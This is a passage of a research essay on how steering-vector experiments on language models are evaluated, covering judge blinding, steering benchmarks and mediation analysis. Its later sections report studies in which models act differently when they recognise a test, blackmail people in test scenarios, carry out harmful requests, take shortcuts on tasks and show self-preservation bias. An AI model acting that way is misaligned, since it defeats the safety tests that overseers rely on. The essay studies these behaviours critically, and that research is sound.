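A judge rating a trait such as honesty or fear should receive steered, unsteered and control answers in random order, with nothing to identify the condition. The rubric should also be neutral. For example, it can ask the judge to rate fear, anger, sadness and calm on the same scale, which does not reveal which emotion the experiment targets. A question such as "Does this answer show the increased fear we expect?" encourages the judge to agree.

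A researcher can measure the bias with a design like Rosenthal's rat experiment. The judge scores the same texts in two separate runs, once with a note that the writer was steered towards honesty and once with a note that the writer was not. If the scores average 6.1 out of 10 with the first note and 5.4 with the second, the judge's expectation accounts for 0.7 points. A steering effect of 0.8 points from a judge that knew the conditions would then be mostly due to expectation.

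Removing the labels may not blind the judge completely. Orne points out that patients in drug trials often realise they are on the placebo because they lack the side effects. Steering has side effects too, such as repeated words or an odd tone, and a judge could use them to recognise the condition. Researchers can test how well the blinding worked by asking the judge to guess which answers were steered. If the judge guesses well, they need control vectors that damage the text to a similar degree.

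Agreement between judges is not enough to show that their scores are accurate. Rivera and Africa report over 99% agreement between a keyword search and a judge model, which is reassuring for a simple question such as whether an answer claims a detection. McKenzie and colleagues got the same results with five judge models when they counted only explicit restarts. But when they used a broader judge that also credited gradual recovery, its top-scoring samples averaged 8.2 from the judge and 3.3 from people who rated them blind. Selecting the top-scoring samples exaggerates the gap, since some of them will have received high scores by mistake, but it was still large enough for the researchers to drop that judge from their quantitative results.

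Human ratings are most useful when researchers compare them with the judge's within each condition. If people and the judge both rate steered answers as more fearful than unsteered ones, their scores will correlate across the whole set, even when the judge can't tell a mildly fearful steered answer from a very fearful one. Human raters also need the same blinding as the judge.

### Copying the run

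Researchers can keep a check question from affecting a model's main task by asking it in a separate run. An efficient way to do this is to process the prompt with the vector applied, save the cache, and make two copies of it, one for the check question and one for the main task.

The researcher can add as many branches as the budget allows, such as one that asks about fear, one that asks about anger, and a third that asks about fear before giving the main task. Comparing the third branch with one that receives only the task measures reactivity directly. Repeating those two branches without the vector completes a Solomon four-group design without recruiting more people. Because answers are sampled randomly, each branch still needs many samples unless the researcher reads the probabilities directly.

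Pearson-Vogel and colleagues came close to this design by asking different questions after the same steered exchange. Researchers using their method also have to decide whether to leave the vector on while the model answers the check, a choice that has no equivalent in human studies.

| Check branch | What it shares with the outcome branch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vector stays on | The text, the steered cache and the vector | The vector may directly favour fear words |
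| Vector off after the prompt | The text and the steered cache | The model is no longer in the same state as during the main task |
| New run without steering | The text only | It can only show what a reader could infer from the text |

Running all three is more informative than choosing one. If the model reports fear only while the vector is on, the report may well come from the vector directly pushing the output towards fear words. If a new run on the same text gives the same report, the text already contained the clue, as it did for the restarts in Llama-3.3-70B. If the report persists with the vector off but does not appear in the new run, it must depend on something in the cache. Even then, a leftover push towards fear words could be the cause.

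Copying the run does not remove cues in the main task, because the task is the same in every branch that includes it. Copying also does not rule out other explanations for the outcome. For example, a fear vector might also make the model suspicious of its users, and that suspicion, rather than fear, could make it refuse their requests. A researcher who thinks of this possibility could measure suspicion in another branch.

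## What do current steering evaluations omit?

Steering benchmarks have become much broader since 2024. Researchers now count side effects, vary the prompts and compare dozens of methods on equal terms. But nearly all of these benchmarks use the same output both as the result and as the evidence that a vector moved its target concept.

### What AxBench rewards

Several later benchmarks borrow their scoring from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, who steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each, towards 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are labels that language models wrote for sparse-autoencoder features, so most of them are topics or kinds of text, such as references to rental services or biographical information. The steered model answers ordinary instructions. A judge model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept (C), for relating to the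 instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three ratings is 0, the overall score is 0. An answer full of the concept's words but unrelated to the instruction therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary average could still give it 1.33.

In one published example, the instruction is to explain natural selection and the concept is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". A model prompted to express the concept calls the subject fascinating, compares nature to a sculptor, and then gives a normal explanation involving birds' beaks. The judge rated this answer 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other two criteria, and the harmonic mean of these ratings gives it a score of 1.5 out of 2. Another answer, steered with an autoencoder feature, begins "Natural selection was a resounding success!"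 and praises the participants. It explains very little, but its ratings of 1, 1 and 2 still give it a score of 1.2, which is above the highest average for any method in the benchmark (1.075).

A few cheerful phrases are enough to score well because the judge is instructed to check only whether the text clearly incorporates the concept, regardless of grammar or logic. This is fair for most AxBench concepts, since a text that mentions rental services does refer to them. It would be a poor way to score honesty, because a model could score well by beginning every answer with "To be completely honest", even if the rest of the answer is false.

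The overall scores also don't show why answers fail. An answer scores 0 overall if it gets a zero for the concept, the instruction or fluency, and at least 1 otherwise. Steering with the difference in means averaged 0.239, so at least three quarters of its answers must have scored 0. Those answers could have lacked the concept, ignored the instruction or been gibberish.

Prompting averaged 0.894, while the best steering vector, a trained one called ReFT-r1, averaged 0.543. But the prompts included instructions to refer to the concept even where this didn't answer the question, and the judge gives higher scores for doing so. The comparison therefore shows that models follow such instructions well, but not that a prompt changes an internal state more than a vector does.

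AxBench also includes a test that resembles a manipulation check. Wu and colleagues used each direction as a probe and measured how well it separated texts with the concept from texts without it. The test involved no steering, so it doesn't show what adding the direction does. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, which suggests that these texts differ largely in vocabulary.

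*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score, from 0 to 4. Its benchmark, SteerEval, tests each kind of behaviour at three levels of detail. For autonomy, the model must express it in any way at the first level, express it through self-directed choices at the second, and include the word "self-authored" at the third. On the personality concepts in Gemma-2-9B, difference-in-means steering scored 3.10 at the first two levels, about as well as a plain prompt (2.99 and 3.21). At the third level, steering scored 0.05 and the prompt scored 3.17.

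Xu and colleagues took two useful precautions in SteerEval. They rewrote the test questions so that the wording wouldn't hint at the target concept, removing one cue that can inflate a steering effect, and they built contrasting answers that differ in as few words as possible. However, the evidence that steering changed the concept still comes from a judge looking for that concept in the output.

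### Adding up the side effects

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerScope, the widest comparison of steering methods. It applies 15 metrics to 23 methods in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen methods change activations, and the other four use prompts or retraining. One metric is AxBench's concept score, and eleven measure side effects, including changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. The last three measure how well steering transfers to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples.

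Yang and colleagues summarise the side effects by expressing each loss as a share of that metric's range and averaging the eleven results. Every activation method that achieved a higher concept score than prompting also had a larger average loss. For example, A-PSR raised the concept score in Gemma-2-9B by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 12%.

On English instructions, A-PSR raised the 9B model's concept score more than prompting did (1.41 versus 1.08), but it also lowered relevance more (0.20 versus 0.04). A developer who needs a very strong effect might prefer A-PSR, especially since its strength is adjustable. A-PSR learns from the same written instructions that prompting uses, so the comparison is partly between a prompt and an imitation of it.

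The result doesn't depend much on weighting the eleven metrics equally. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in over 99.8% of them no other method beat prompting on both the concept score and side effects. When they skewed the sampling towards weightings dominated by a few metrics, the share fell to 89% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger.

The average loss has a more serious weakness when used for a manipulation check, because gains cancel losses. If a vector raises a model's mathematics score by 10 points and lowers its truthfulness score by 10 points, the changes sum to zero, although either could explain a change in behaviour. SteeringSafety prevents this by squaring each change. Yang and colleagues average each metric over all the concepts before combining the metrics, so gains on one concept can also cancel losses on another.

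The side effects that current evaluations measure are also general, such as changes in mathematics or refusals. A vector for rental services may well affect neither but increase talk of sales, loans and every other kind of commerce. SteerScope would find no side effects in that case. AxBench includes neighbouring concepts, such as other meanings of a related word, but only in its detection test.

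Unlike the other benchmarks, SteerScope includes a label-shuffled control vector, which Yang and colleagues tested at its own best strength. On English instructions in Gemma-2-9B, the control raised the concept score by 0.03, compared with 0.46 for the real difference in means. Two published methods, Spherical Steering and AUSteer, improved the overall score by less than the control did. Without the control, the small gain from Spherical Steering might have looked like a weak success.

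Yang and colleagues also reversed the sign of the vectors in the smaller model and measured its general knowledge. Some of the original vectors had slightly improved knowledge at low strengths, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The gains therefore came from the vectors' content rather than from just any small disturbance.

The tests in other languages give some convergent evidence, though Yang and colleagues present them as a test of generalisation. In the smaller model, the difference in means raised the concept score by 0.31 on English prompts and by the same amount on average in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. If the model answered in the language of the prompt, a push towards particular English words could hardly explain the gains in the other four languages. But the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the others, so a method that looks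 acceptable in English may do much more damage elsewhere.

Even the concept score is a rough measure. Five people rated samples of steered text for the AxBench researchers, and their ratings correlated with one another at 0.57 and with the judge's at 0.58. Yang and colleagues take this as support for the judge, because it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. The correlation of 0.57 also suggests that people don't agree very closely on what counts as expressing these concepts.

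### Multiple choice and open text

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, described how a steered model's multiple-choice answers can differ from its open-ended ones, a problem that newer benchmarks have only partly solved. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility, meaning acceptance of changes that humans want to make to the model. The steered model chose "yes" when asked, with "yes" and "no" as options, whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone. When asked the same question without options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

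They then took 50 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, had GPT-4 write one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that showed the opposite, and measured how likely each was under the steered model. A good vector should make the first more likely and the second less likely. The corrigibility vector made the second somewhat less likely but didn't make the first more likely. A vector for short-sightedness made both less likely, so it would have counted as a success if only the far-sighted continuations had been scored.

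Pres and colleagues acknowledge that the test relies on wording from GPT-4 that Llama might never produce. But sampling the model's own text can also mislead. With the short-sightedness vector, the model's sampled answer was to wait a year for a better car, which makes the steering look like a failure. At the word that decided the answer, however, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words. The vector had changed the model's probabilities considerably, and sampling again could easily have produced the opposite answer.

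Two years later, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, still used multiple-choice questions throughout. Their benchmark is otherwise demanding. It fixes one steering strength for each method and model, as a developer would have to, and then applies three gates:

| Gate | What the method has to achieve |
|---|---|
| Control | Average probability of the target answer at least 0.70, and at least 0.15 higher than without steering; accuracy at least 5 points higher; variance across questions at most 0.02 |
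| Usefulness | Accuracy on general benchmarks falls by at most 2 points |
| Robustness | Under the worst change to the prompt, the probability of the target answer stays at 80% or more of its usual value |

Ding and colleagues published verdicts for refusal using two methods, a difference in means and Inference-Time Intervention, in four models. All eight combinations of method and model failed the first gate. Only the four that used a difference in means passed the second gate, and only the difference in means in Gemma-7B passed the third.

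Steering sometimes had an effect even when it failed the first gate. In Gemma-7B, Inference-Time Intervention raised the probability of the refusing answer from 0.42 to 0.64, a larger gain than the gate requires, but failed because 0.64 is below the 0.70 threshold. In Llama-2-7B, steering with the difference in means raised the probability from 0.65 to 0.77, which is high enough, but the gain was too small. Both requirements are reasonable for a product, but the starting level should matter less for a claim about whether a vector moves a concept.

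The single pass at the third gate is even less informative. In Gemma-7B, the worst change to the prompt lowered the probability of the target answer from 0.58 to 0.48. The method passed because the ratio was 0.83, although 0.48 is no better than chance with two options. In Llama-2-7B, the probability fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and the same method failed. Because the gate uses a ratio, it favoured the vector with the lower starting probability.

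One change was to write the question in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The probability of the refusing answer then fell to between 0.46 and 0.51 in all eight combinations, most likely because these small models couldn't read the question. The ratio compares one steered run with another, so it can't show whether the vector stopped working or the model didn't understand the question. Comparing the difference between steered and unsteered answers, with and without the encoding, would distinguish these two cases.

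Another change replaced the option labels A and B with 1 and 2. For the difference in means, this moved the probability of refusal by at most 0.05 in any model. This is mildly reassuring, but the order of the options stayed the same, so a vector that favours whichever option comes first would still pass. Cross-encoding tests also change which label carries which meaning.

### Averages that hide the wrong direction

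In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on 40 multiple-choice datasets and also examined the effect on each input. The effect varied widely, and on some datasets the vector moved the model away from the target behaviour on a large share of inputs. An average can hide this. Suppose steering raises the probability of the target answer by 0.30 on 70 questions and lowers it by 0.20 on the other 30. The average gain is still 0.15, which meets FaithSteer-BENCH's requirement.

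The limit on variance in FaithSteer-BENCH would catch this case, where the variance is about 0.05. Ding and colleagues report the same variance for the difference in means on refusal in Llama-2-7B, with an average gain of 0.12. If the gains followed a bell curve, about 30% of the questions would have moved the wrong way. The exact share could be quite different, since probabilities can't follow a bell curve very closely, so it would be better to publish it directly. Researchers who run every prompt with and without the vector already have the data.

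*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) looks for a way to predict which vectors will be unreliable. A difference-in-means vector averages the differences between many pairs of examples, and those differences may point in different directions. For example, differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average as two differences of (1, 0), but neither points in the direction of that average. Braun and colleagues found that vectors steered better when the differences pointed in similar directions, and when the examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector.

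In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered models towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits and impersonations of public figures, and found that measures of separation did not predict which vectors would succeed. One possible reason is that a direction can separate ordinary texts well and still steer badly, as AxBench's autoencoder features did.

Geometry can help predict whether a vector will have a consistent effect, but not what the effect is, so even a perfect geometric predictor would not be a manipulation check. A vector built from examples in which the trait is always option A would score very well on both measures, although it might encode little except the letter.

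### What the benchmarks cover

The table compares the benchmarks with the kinds of evidence that a claim about a concept needs.

| Evidence | Pres and colleagues | AxBench | SteerEval | FaithSteer-BENCH | SteerScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent check of the concept | No | No; detection test uses unsteered text | No | No; internal readings measure the shift, not the concept | No |
| Several measures of the concept | Partly; likelihoods and sample answers | One judge score | One judge score | Two scores from the same questions | One judge score |
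| Neighbouring concepts | One case: sycophancy vector tested on truthfulness | In the detection test only | No | No | General side effects only |
| Re-encoded answers | One question asked with and without options | Not needed; free text | Not needed; free text | A/B changed to 1/2, same order | Not needed for the concept score; prompts in five languages |
| Control vectors | No | No | No | No | Label-shuffled; sign-reversed for one test |
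| Blind judging | No judge | Prompt names the concept, not the method | Judge scores a named concept | No judge | Prompt names the concept, not the method |
| Results per input | Plotted for each continuation | Averages; win rates per concept | Averages | Variance across questions | Averages; spread across training samples |

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. AxBench already has neighbouring concepts for its detection test and could score steered answers on those concepts too. Every benchmark could report the share of inputs on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Control vectors need more computation, but SteerScope included one while comparing 23 methods.

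The first row is the most important. Each benchmark uses the same measure to judge whether the concept moved and whether steering succeeded. Adding metrics doesn't solve this if they all measure something else. Measuring eleven side effects, as SteerScope does, helps rule out damage to the model, but it can't show that a vector labelled "honesty" changed honesty.

FaithSteer-BENCH comes closest to measuring something separate from behaviour, because it also records how steering changes later activations. Ding and colleagues used Inference-Time Intervention to steer Llama-2-13B towards refusal, and compared ordinary questions with questions in Base64. The change in activations was larger in Base64, and its direction was much more consistent across questions (0.91 compared with 0.60, where 1 means always the same direction). Yet the probability of the refusing answer fell from 0.75 to 0.49.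 The activation measurements confirmed that the researchers had delivered the vector, but they looked best in Base64, where the vector no longer produced the intended behaviour.

### When only the output matters

A developer might argue that practical control doesn't require manipulation checks, because if steering produces the text users want, it doesn't matter whether the vector changed a concept or only the words.

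Judging steering by its output is right when the text itself is the goal and the tests resemble the way people will use the model. The clearest case is SteerEval's third level, where the aim might be to include the word "self-authored". A program can search for the word, and an answer that contains it has met the aim, however the vector worked. The same applies when the goal is shorter answers or a chatbot that keeps mentioning a landmark. For such purposes, SteerScope measures roughly what a developer needs to know: how strong the effect is, what side effects it has and whether a prompt would do better.

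The reply is weaker when the tests differ from how the model is used. A developer who relied on the multiple-choice result for corrigibility would have shipped a model that agreed to changes when the prompt offered two options and objected otherwise. Nobody can test every prompt in advance, so even a developer who cares only about behaviour needs some idea of what the vector changed in order to guess how the model will behave on untested prompts.

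Judging steering by the model's output fails altogether when the target isn't a property of the text. An answer is honest if it matches what the model has worked out, so a judge who sees only the answer can't tell a lie from a mistake. Similarly, suppose researchers steer a model to treat a safety test as a real situation, and it then behaves well. This could mean that the vector worked and the model is safe, or that the vector failed and the model behaved well because it had detected the test.

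## When does a steering result explain why a model behaves as it does?

Suppose researchers apply a steering vector meant to make a model treat a safety test as real use, and the model starts blackmailing people in the test scenario. They might conclude that it had behaved well only because it recognised the test, but this assumes that the vector weakened that recognition and that the weaker recognition led to the blackmail. If the vector caused the blackmail in some other way, their explanation is wrong, and they may also misjudge how the model will behave in real use.

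### From the vector to the concept to the behaviour

Statisticians call the middle step in such a chain a mediator. In the simplest case,

M = aX + U

Y = bM + cX + W

Here X is 1 with the vector and 0 without it, M is the strength of the concept, and Y is the behaviour. U and W stand for everything else that affects M and Y. Adding the vector changes the concept's strength by a, and each unit of that strength changes the behaviour by b. The vector may also change the behaviour by c through routes that bypass the concept, so its total effect is ab + c.

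A manipulation check estimates a, the steering vector's effect on the targeted state. The outcome measure estimates the vector's total effect on behavior, ab + c, where b is the state's effect on behavior and c is the vector's effect through other routes. Suppose a vector raises a model's fear by 2 points and its refusals by 10 percentage points. Fear could account for all of the extra refusals (b = 5, c = 0) or none of them (b = 0, c = 10), and a more accurate measure of fear wouldn't show which.

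Comparing how often the model refuses with how afraid it seems in each run is a weak way to estimate b, because something else may affect both fear and refusal. Schachter's regrouping by anxiety has the same weakness. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) studied three open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A judge model picked out passages where the reasoning suggested that the user might be running a test. In QwQ-32B, 16% of these passages came from answers that carried out a harmful request, compared with 39% of the passages that showed no sign of recognising a test. The other two models showed the same pattern, so recognising a test seems to make models refuse.

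Yet when Abdelnabi and Salem intervened to raise test awareness, all three models carried out more of the harmful tasks. The two results come from different sets of tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. Abdelnabi and Salem suspect that the passages without signs of awareness tended to come from milder requests, which would explain the correlation. A blatantly harmful request can both raise a model's test awareness and make it refuse, even if the awareness has no effect on the refusal.

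### Blocking the concept

A stronger design manipulates the mediator as well. The researcher applies the vector, stops the concept from changing further along in the model, and sees whether the effect on behaviour disappears. This takes four conditions, shown here with invented rates of blackmail:

| | Recognition of the test free to change | Recognition of the test blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Without the vector | 10% | 12% |
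| With the vector | 40% | 16% |

The vector adds 30 points when recognition can change and only 4 when it can't, so most of the effect depends on recognition. If the vector still added 30 points with recognition blocked, the effect would more likely come from something else, even if the vector had clearly passed its manipulation check.

The block can be circular, just as a probe reading can. Suppose the researcher blocks the concept by removing the activation's component along the steering vector itself. With u as the vector's direction scaled to length one,

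(h + αv) − ((h + αv)·u)u = h − (h·u)u

Removing the direction of the steering vector v at the layer where v was added leaves exactly what the same removal would leave in an unsteered run. The effect on behaviour would therefore vanish even if v only favoured the letter A. Blocking at a later layer has much the same problem, because v stays in the residual stream. The block should instead act on what the model computes from v. For example, a researcher can hold the outputs of particular attention heads at their values from an unsteered run, or build a separate direction for the concept, make it perpendicular to v, and remove it.

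A block needs its own controls because it might damage the behaviour directly, for example by leaving the model unable to write a coherent blackmail email. One control is to check that a different vector, such as one for hostility, still raises blackmail with the block in place. Another is to remove a random component of the same size from the activation, which should leave the original effect intact. If the effect survives the real block, the model may also have carried the concept along a route that the block missed.

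*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* starts from a model fine-tuned to behave differently in tests, and splits the usual direction for "test versus real use" into one part for recognising the situation and another for choosing the action. Steering along a recognition direction made the model act more as it does in tests, without a proportional rise in how often it said it was being tested. Experiments that combined steering with ablation suggested that such statements, once made, strengthen the change in behaviour. They can therefore be part of the cause of the behaviour, whereas a manipulation check would assume they are only a sign of awareness.

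### What changed when models stopped mentioning tests?

Abdelnabi and Salem's full experiment shows why the mediator matters. They claim that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, changes how readily the model carries out harmful requests. They trained a probe on the passages the judge had picked out, then strengthened or weakened the probe's direction in 800 of the model's neurons. This changed the weights rather than the activations, but the same questions apply.

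They used the judge's reading of the reasoning as their check. To measure the outcome, they asked the models to perform tasks such as forging a transcript from a real university or an invented one like "Test University", and a program recorded whether the model produced the document.

| Model | Edit | Reasoning mentions evaluation | Harmful task done, real name | Harmful task done, invented name |
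|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | None | 17.7% | 36.2% | 69.7% |
| | Less aware | 0.8% | 28.8% | 53.0% |
| | More aware | 57.9% | 56.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 22.9% | 20.1% | 37.5% |
| | Less aware | 6.2% | 41.8% | 68.0% |
| | More aware | 44.7% | 22.2% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | None | 11.7% | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| | Less aware | 0.9% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| | More aware | 27.9% | 27.5% | 40.2% |

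The check passed in all three models, but suppressing awareness roughly doubled harmful compliance in Qwen3 and lowered it in the other two. Abdelnabi and Salem infer that hidden awareness had been reducing Qwen3's harmful compliance. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out several other explanations.

The edit may have removed talk about tests without removing the recognition. The judge scores only what the model writes, and the edits used a probe from one of the last layers, where vectors tend to affect word choice directly. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time and the older Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. But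 Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted less often, in 2.3% of cases against 11.0%.

The edits also changed a related belief, that the scenario is fictional and has no real consequences. In Distill-Qwen, the edit towards awareness raised mentions of evaluation by 16 points and signs of belief that the scenario is fictional by 34 points. The unedited models were already much more willing to forge a document for an invented university than for a real one. If a model carries out more harmful tasks after the edit, the cause may therefore be a belief that the scenario is fictional rather than a belief that it is being evaluated. To test this, a researcher could apply the edit while the prompt gives convincing evidence that the consequences are real. If the extra compliance disappears, it probably came from the belief that the scenario was fictional.

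In Qwen3, the edits may also have damaged the model's ability to refuse, since edits in both directions raised compliance, though the edit towards awareness raised it only slightly. The suppressing edits were up to five times as strong as the others, so they could have done more damage. Testing edits of the same size along other directions would show how much of the doubling came from awareness.

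The check and the outcome also come from different prompts. Abdelnabi and Salem measured awareness on two sets of harmful requests, where they found no significant change in compliance. They suggest that the judge was poor at recognising partial compliance, so they built the transcript task, which has a simpler yes-or-no outcome. Reporting awareness on that task as well would at least show whether steering changed awareness on the task where it changed behaviour.

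A null result needs a manipulation check as much as a positive result does. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed evaluation awareness to test whether models were hiding a bias towards protecting themselves from replacement. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, the bias score hardly changed, which the paper takes as evidence against such hiding. But words that signal awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the unsteered model's reasoning, so a drop in their frequency could show almost nothing about whether suppression had worked. In Qwen3-30B, steering towards awareness and steering away from it both lowered the score, from 33% to 27% and 22% respectively. Steering could have produced that pattern by disrupting the model's answers, even if awareness played no role.

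### Control vectors in system cards

Anthropic uses this kind of steering in the system cards for its models. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, inhibiting evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a comparison with control vectors, in which one vector raised misaligned behaviour above the unsteered rates of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but not above that of Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the random controls had substantially smaller effects.

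The random controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance would have had the same effect. It is less clear why the other vectors had weaker effects. The successful vector may have suppressed awareness more than they did, or it may have changed something else, such as the model's caution. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by measuring how much each vector lowers awareness on an independent test. If awareness mediates the effect, the vectors that lower it most should also raise misbehaviour most.

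Anthropic used an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) to look for awareness that the model hadn't put into words. This is a better check than counting mentions of tests, but its accuracy is uncertain. Donnelly and colleagues built an oracle for Qwen3.5-27B and tested it on a model whose awareness they could label. The oracle's best reading separated aware from unaware cases with a median score of 0.63 on four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance. The same base model without the oracle training reached 0.58 when they chose its best reading the same way.

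The UK AI Security Institute attempted a replication in the open model GLM-5. Vectors unrelated to evaluation, including one about placing things on shelves, changed the rate of blackmail as much as evaluation-awareness vectors did, gentic.news reports. The unrelated vectors are useful as a control because they show that the evaluation-awareness vectors' supposed meaning isn't needed to explain their effect, although the article concludes that unrelated vectors can't serve as a neutral baseline. The result may conflict with Anthropic's because this control was more demanding than Anthropic's random vectors, or because the models differ.

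The vectors don't always carry over to a new model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried four of the contrasts from Claude's system cards on the open model Kimi-K2.5, and only the fiction-versus-reality contrast steered evaluation awareness. That vector also changed harmfulness, so a rise in harmful behaviour could have come from either change. A new vector steered awareness in both directions but reduced harm at every strength. If awareness were the main cause of good behaviour, suppressing it should have increased harm.

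The November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is an example of how measurement can take the place of a causal test. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the model's audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A score of 6 means that the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. But a judge has to infer that connection, and cheema complains that the card gives little or no information about the effect's size or direction. Even a perfect count of aware transcripts would leave b unknown. Anthropic was more specific in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the behavioural effects seen so far as modest.

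The effect may be larger in newer models, at least in some settings. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced shortcut-taking from 34% to 7% of runs. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). This was a quick test of a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

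The line states that the model is in a test, but it also states that the model's *behaviour* is under examination, which hints at what the tester wants. A line describing the environment as a benchmark of running speed would still disclose the test without giving that hint. A researcher could also add the original line while suppressing awareness with a vector. If the line then stops reducing cheating, that would support the idea that these two quite different manipulations both affect cheating through awareness.

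### A model with a known habit

In an ordinary safety test, nobody knows how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real, so more blackmail after steering might reflect its true behaviour or an artefact of the vector. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* by training a model to have a known habit. It writes type hints (optional notes about what kind of data each variable holds) in its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment (real use). It also treats any interaction with a certain fictional company as an evaluation.

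To test whether steering can make a model act as if it were deployed, the researchers gave the model every reason to think it was in an evaluation and checked whether steering made the type hints go away. Steering towards deployment reduced them. This is the nearest thing to a calibrated check, like testing a scale with a known weight, because the researchers know what the model does in each situation and therefore what a successful vector should produce.

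The vector might still have removed the type hints without suppressing the model's awareness of being evaluated. It could have discouraged them directly, although this is less likely because Hua and colleagues built the vector from the model as it was before the special training. Or steering might have disrupted a recently learned habit and returned the model to its old way of writing code. Testing the vector on a second model with the opposite habit, type hints in deployment and none in evaluations, would separate these explanations. Suppressing awareness should make that model add type hints during evaluations. Directly discouraging type hints would not, and neither would disrupting the new habit if the model rarely wrote them before training.

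Donnelly and colleagues extended the idea beyond code. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to stop discussing evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning, while still putting the symbol in its answers.

Steering with one of Hua and colleagues' directions could make the symbol more or less frequent. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5% of answers without steering, 41% with steering towards evaluation and 0.2% with steering towards deployment. Damage to a learned habit can't easily explain the increase. But on MMLU, a set of exam questions, steering towards deployment lowered the rate only from 99.7% to 90.6%, whereas a sentence in the prompt saying that this was not an evaluation lowered it to 0.1%. Steering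 apparently couldn't override strong signs of a test, so a team that calibrated its vector only on HarmBench would have overestimated the vector's effect.

The same direction also failed as a detector. When it was read just before the model began its reasoning, its median score for distinguishing answers with the symbol from answers without it was 0.49, no better than chance. None of ten different probes scored above 0.66. A successful steering vector therefore still needs a separate check, even in a model built to make checking easy.

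Success in a model like this may not transfer to ordinary models. Training can create a simple link between a cue and a habit where an ordinary model has a loose collection of suspicions. In Donnelly and colleagues' model, the symbol tended to appear on prompts that the original model had identified as test questions (a correlation of 0.42), but it was almost uncorrelated with the original model's suspicions about the user's intentions (−0.09). Safety tests often raise suspicions about the user's intentions, because a strange or harmful request may be the only clue that the prompt is a test.

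The symbol also did not work as a label outside the formats used in training. On a set of agentic misalignment scenarios, where the model acts through tools, it appeared in only 0.4% of answers, even when the prompt included an explicit statement that this was an evaluation. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used this kind of scenario for their blackmail tests. A vector could pass calibration on exam questions and still have a different effect in these scenarios.

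A calibrated model is still useful for ruling vectors out. If a method can't suppress a simple habit that researchers deliberately trained into the model, there is little reason to trust it with an unknown one. Success is weaker evidence, but it is more convincing when the method works across trained models with different cues, habits and training methods.

### Emotion, or only good and bad?

Valence, meaning how positive or negative something is, is a particularly obvious alternative explanation for the effects of emotion vectors. Fear, anger and sadness are all unpleasant, so a vector named after one of them may represent little more than valence. In Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion vectors that influenced the model's preferences, sycophancy and reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored). They claim that representations of emotions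 help to produce these behaviours.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, examined how much such vectors overlap with positive and negative sentiment. They used labelled online comments to build directions for eight emotions in two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. Each direction pointed from the average of the other seven emotions towards the named emotion. The eight directions add up to zero, so they span seven dimensions.

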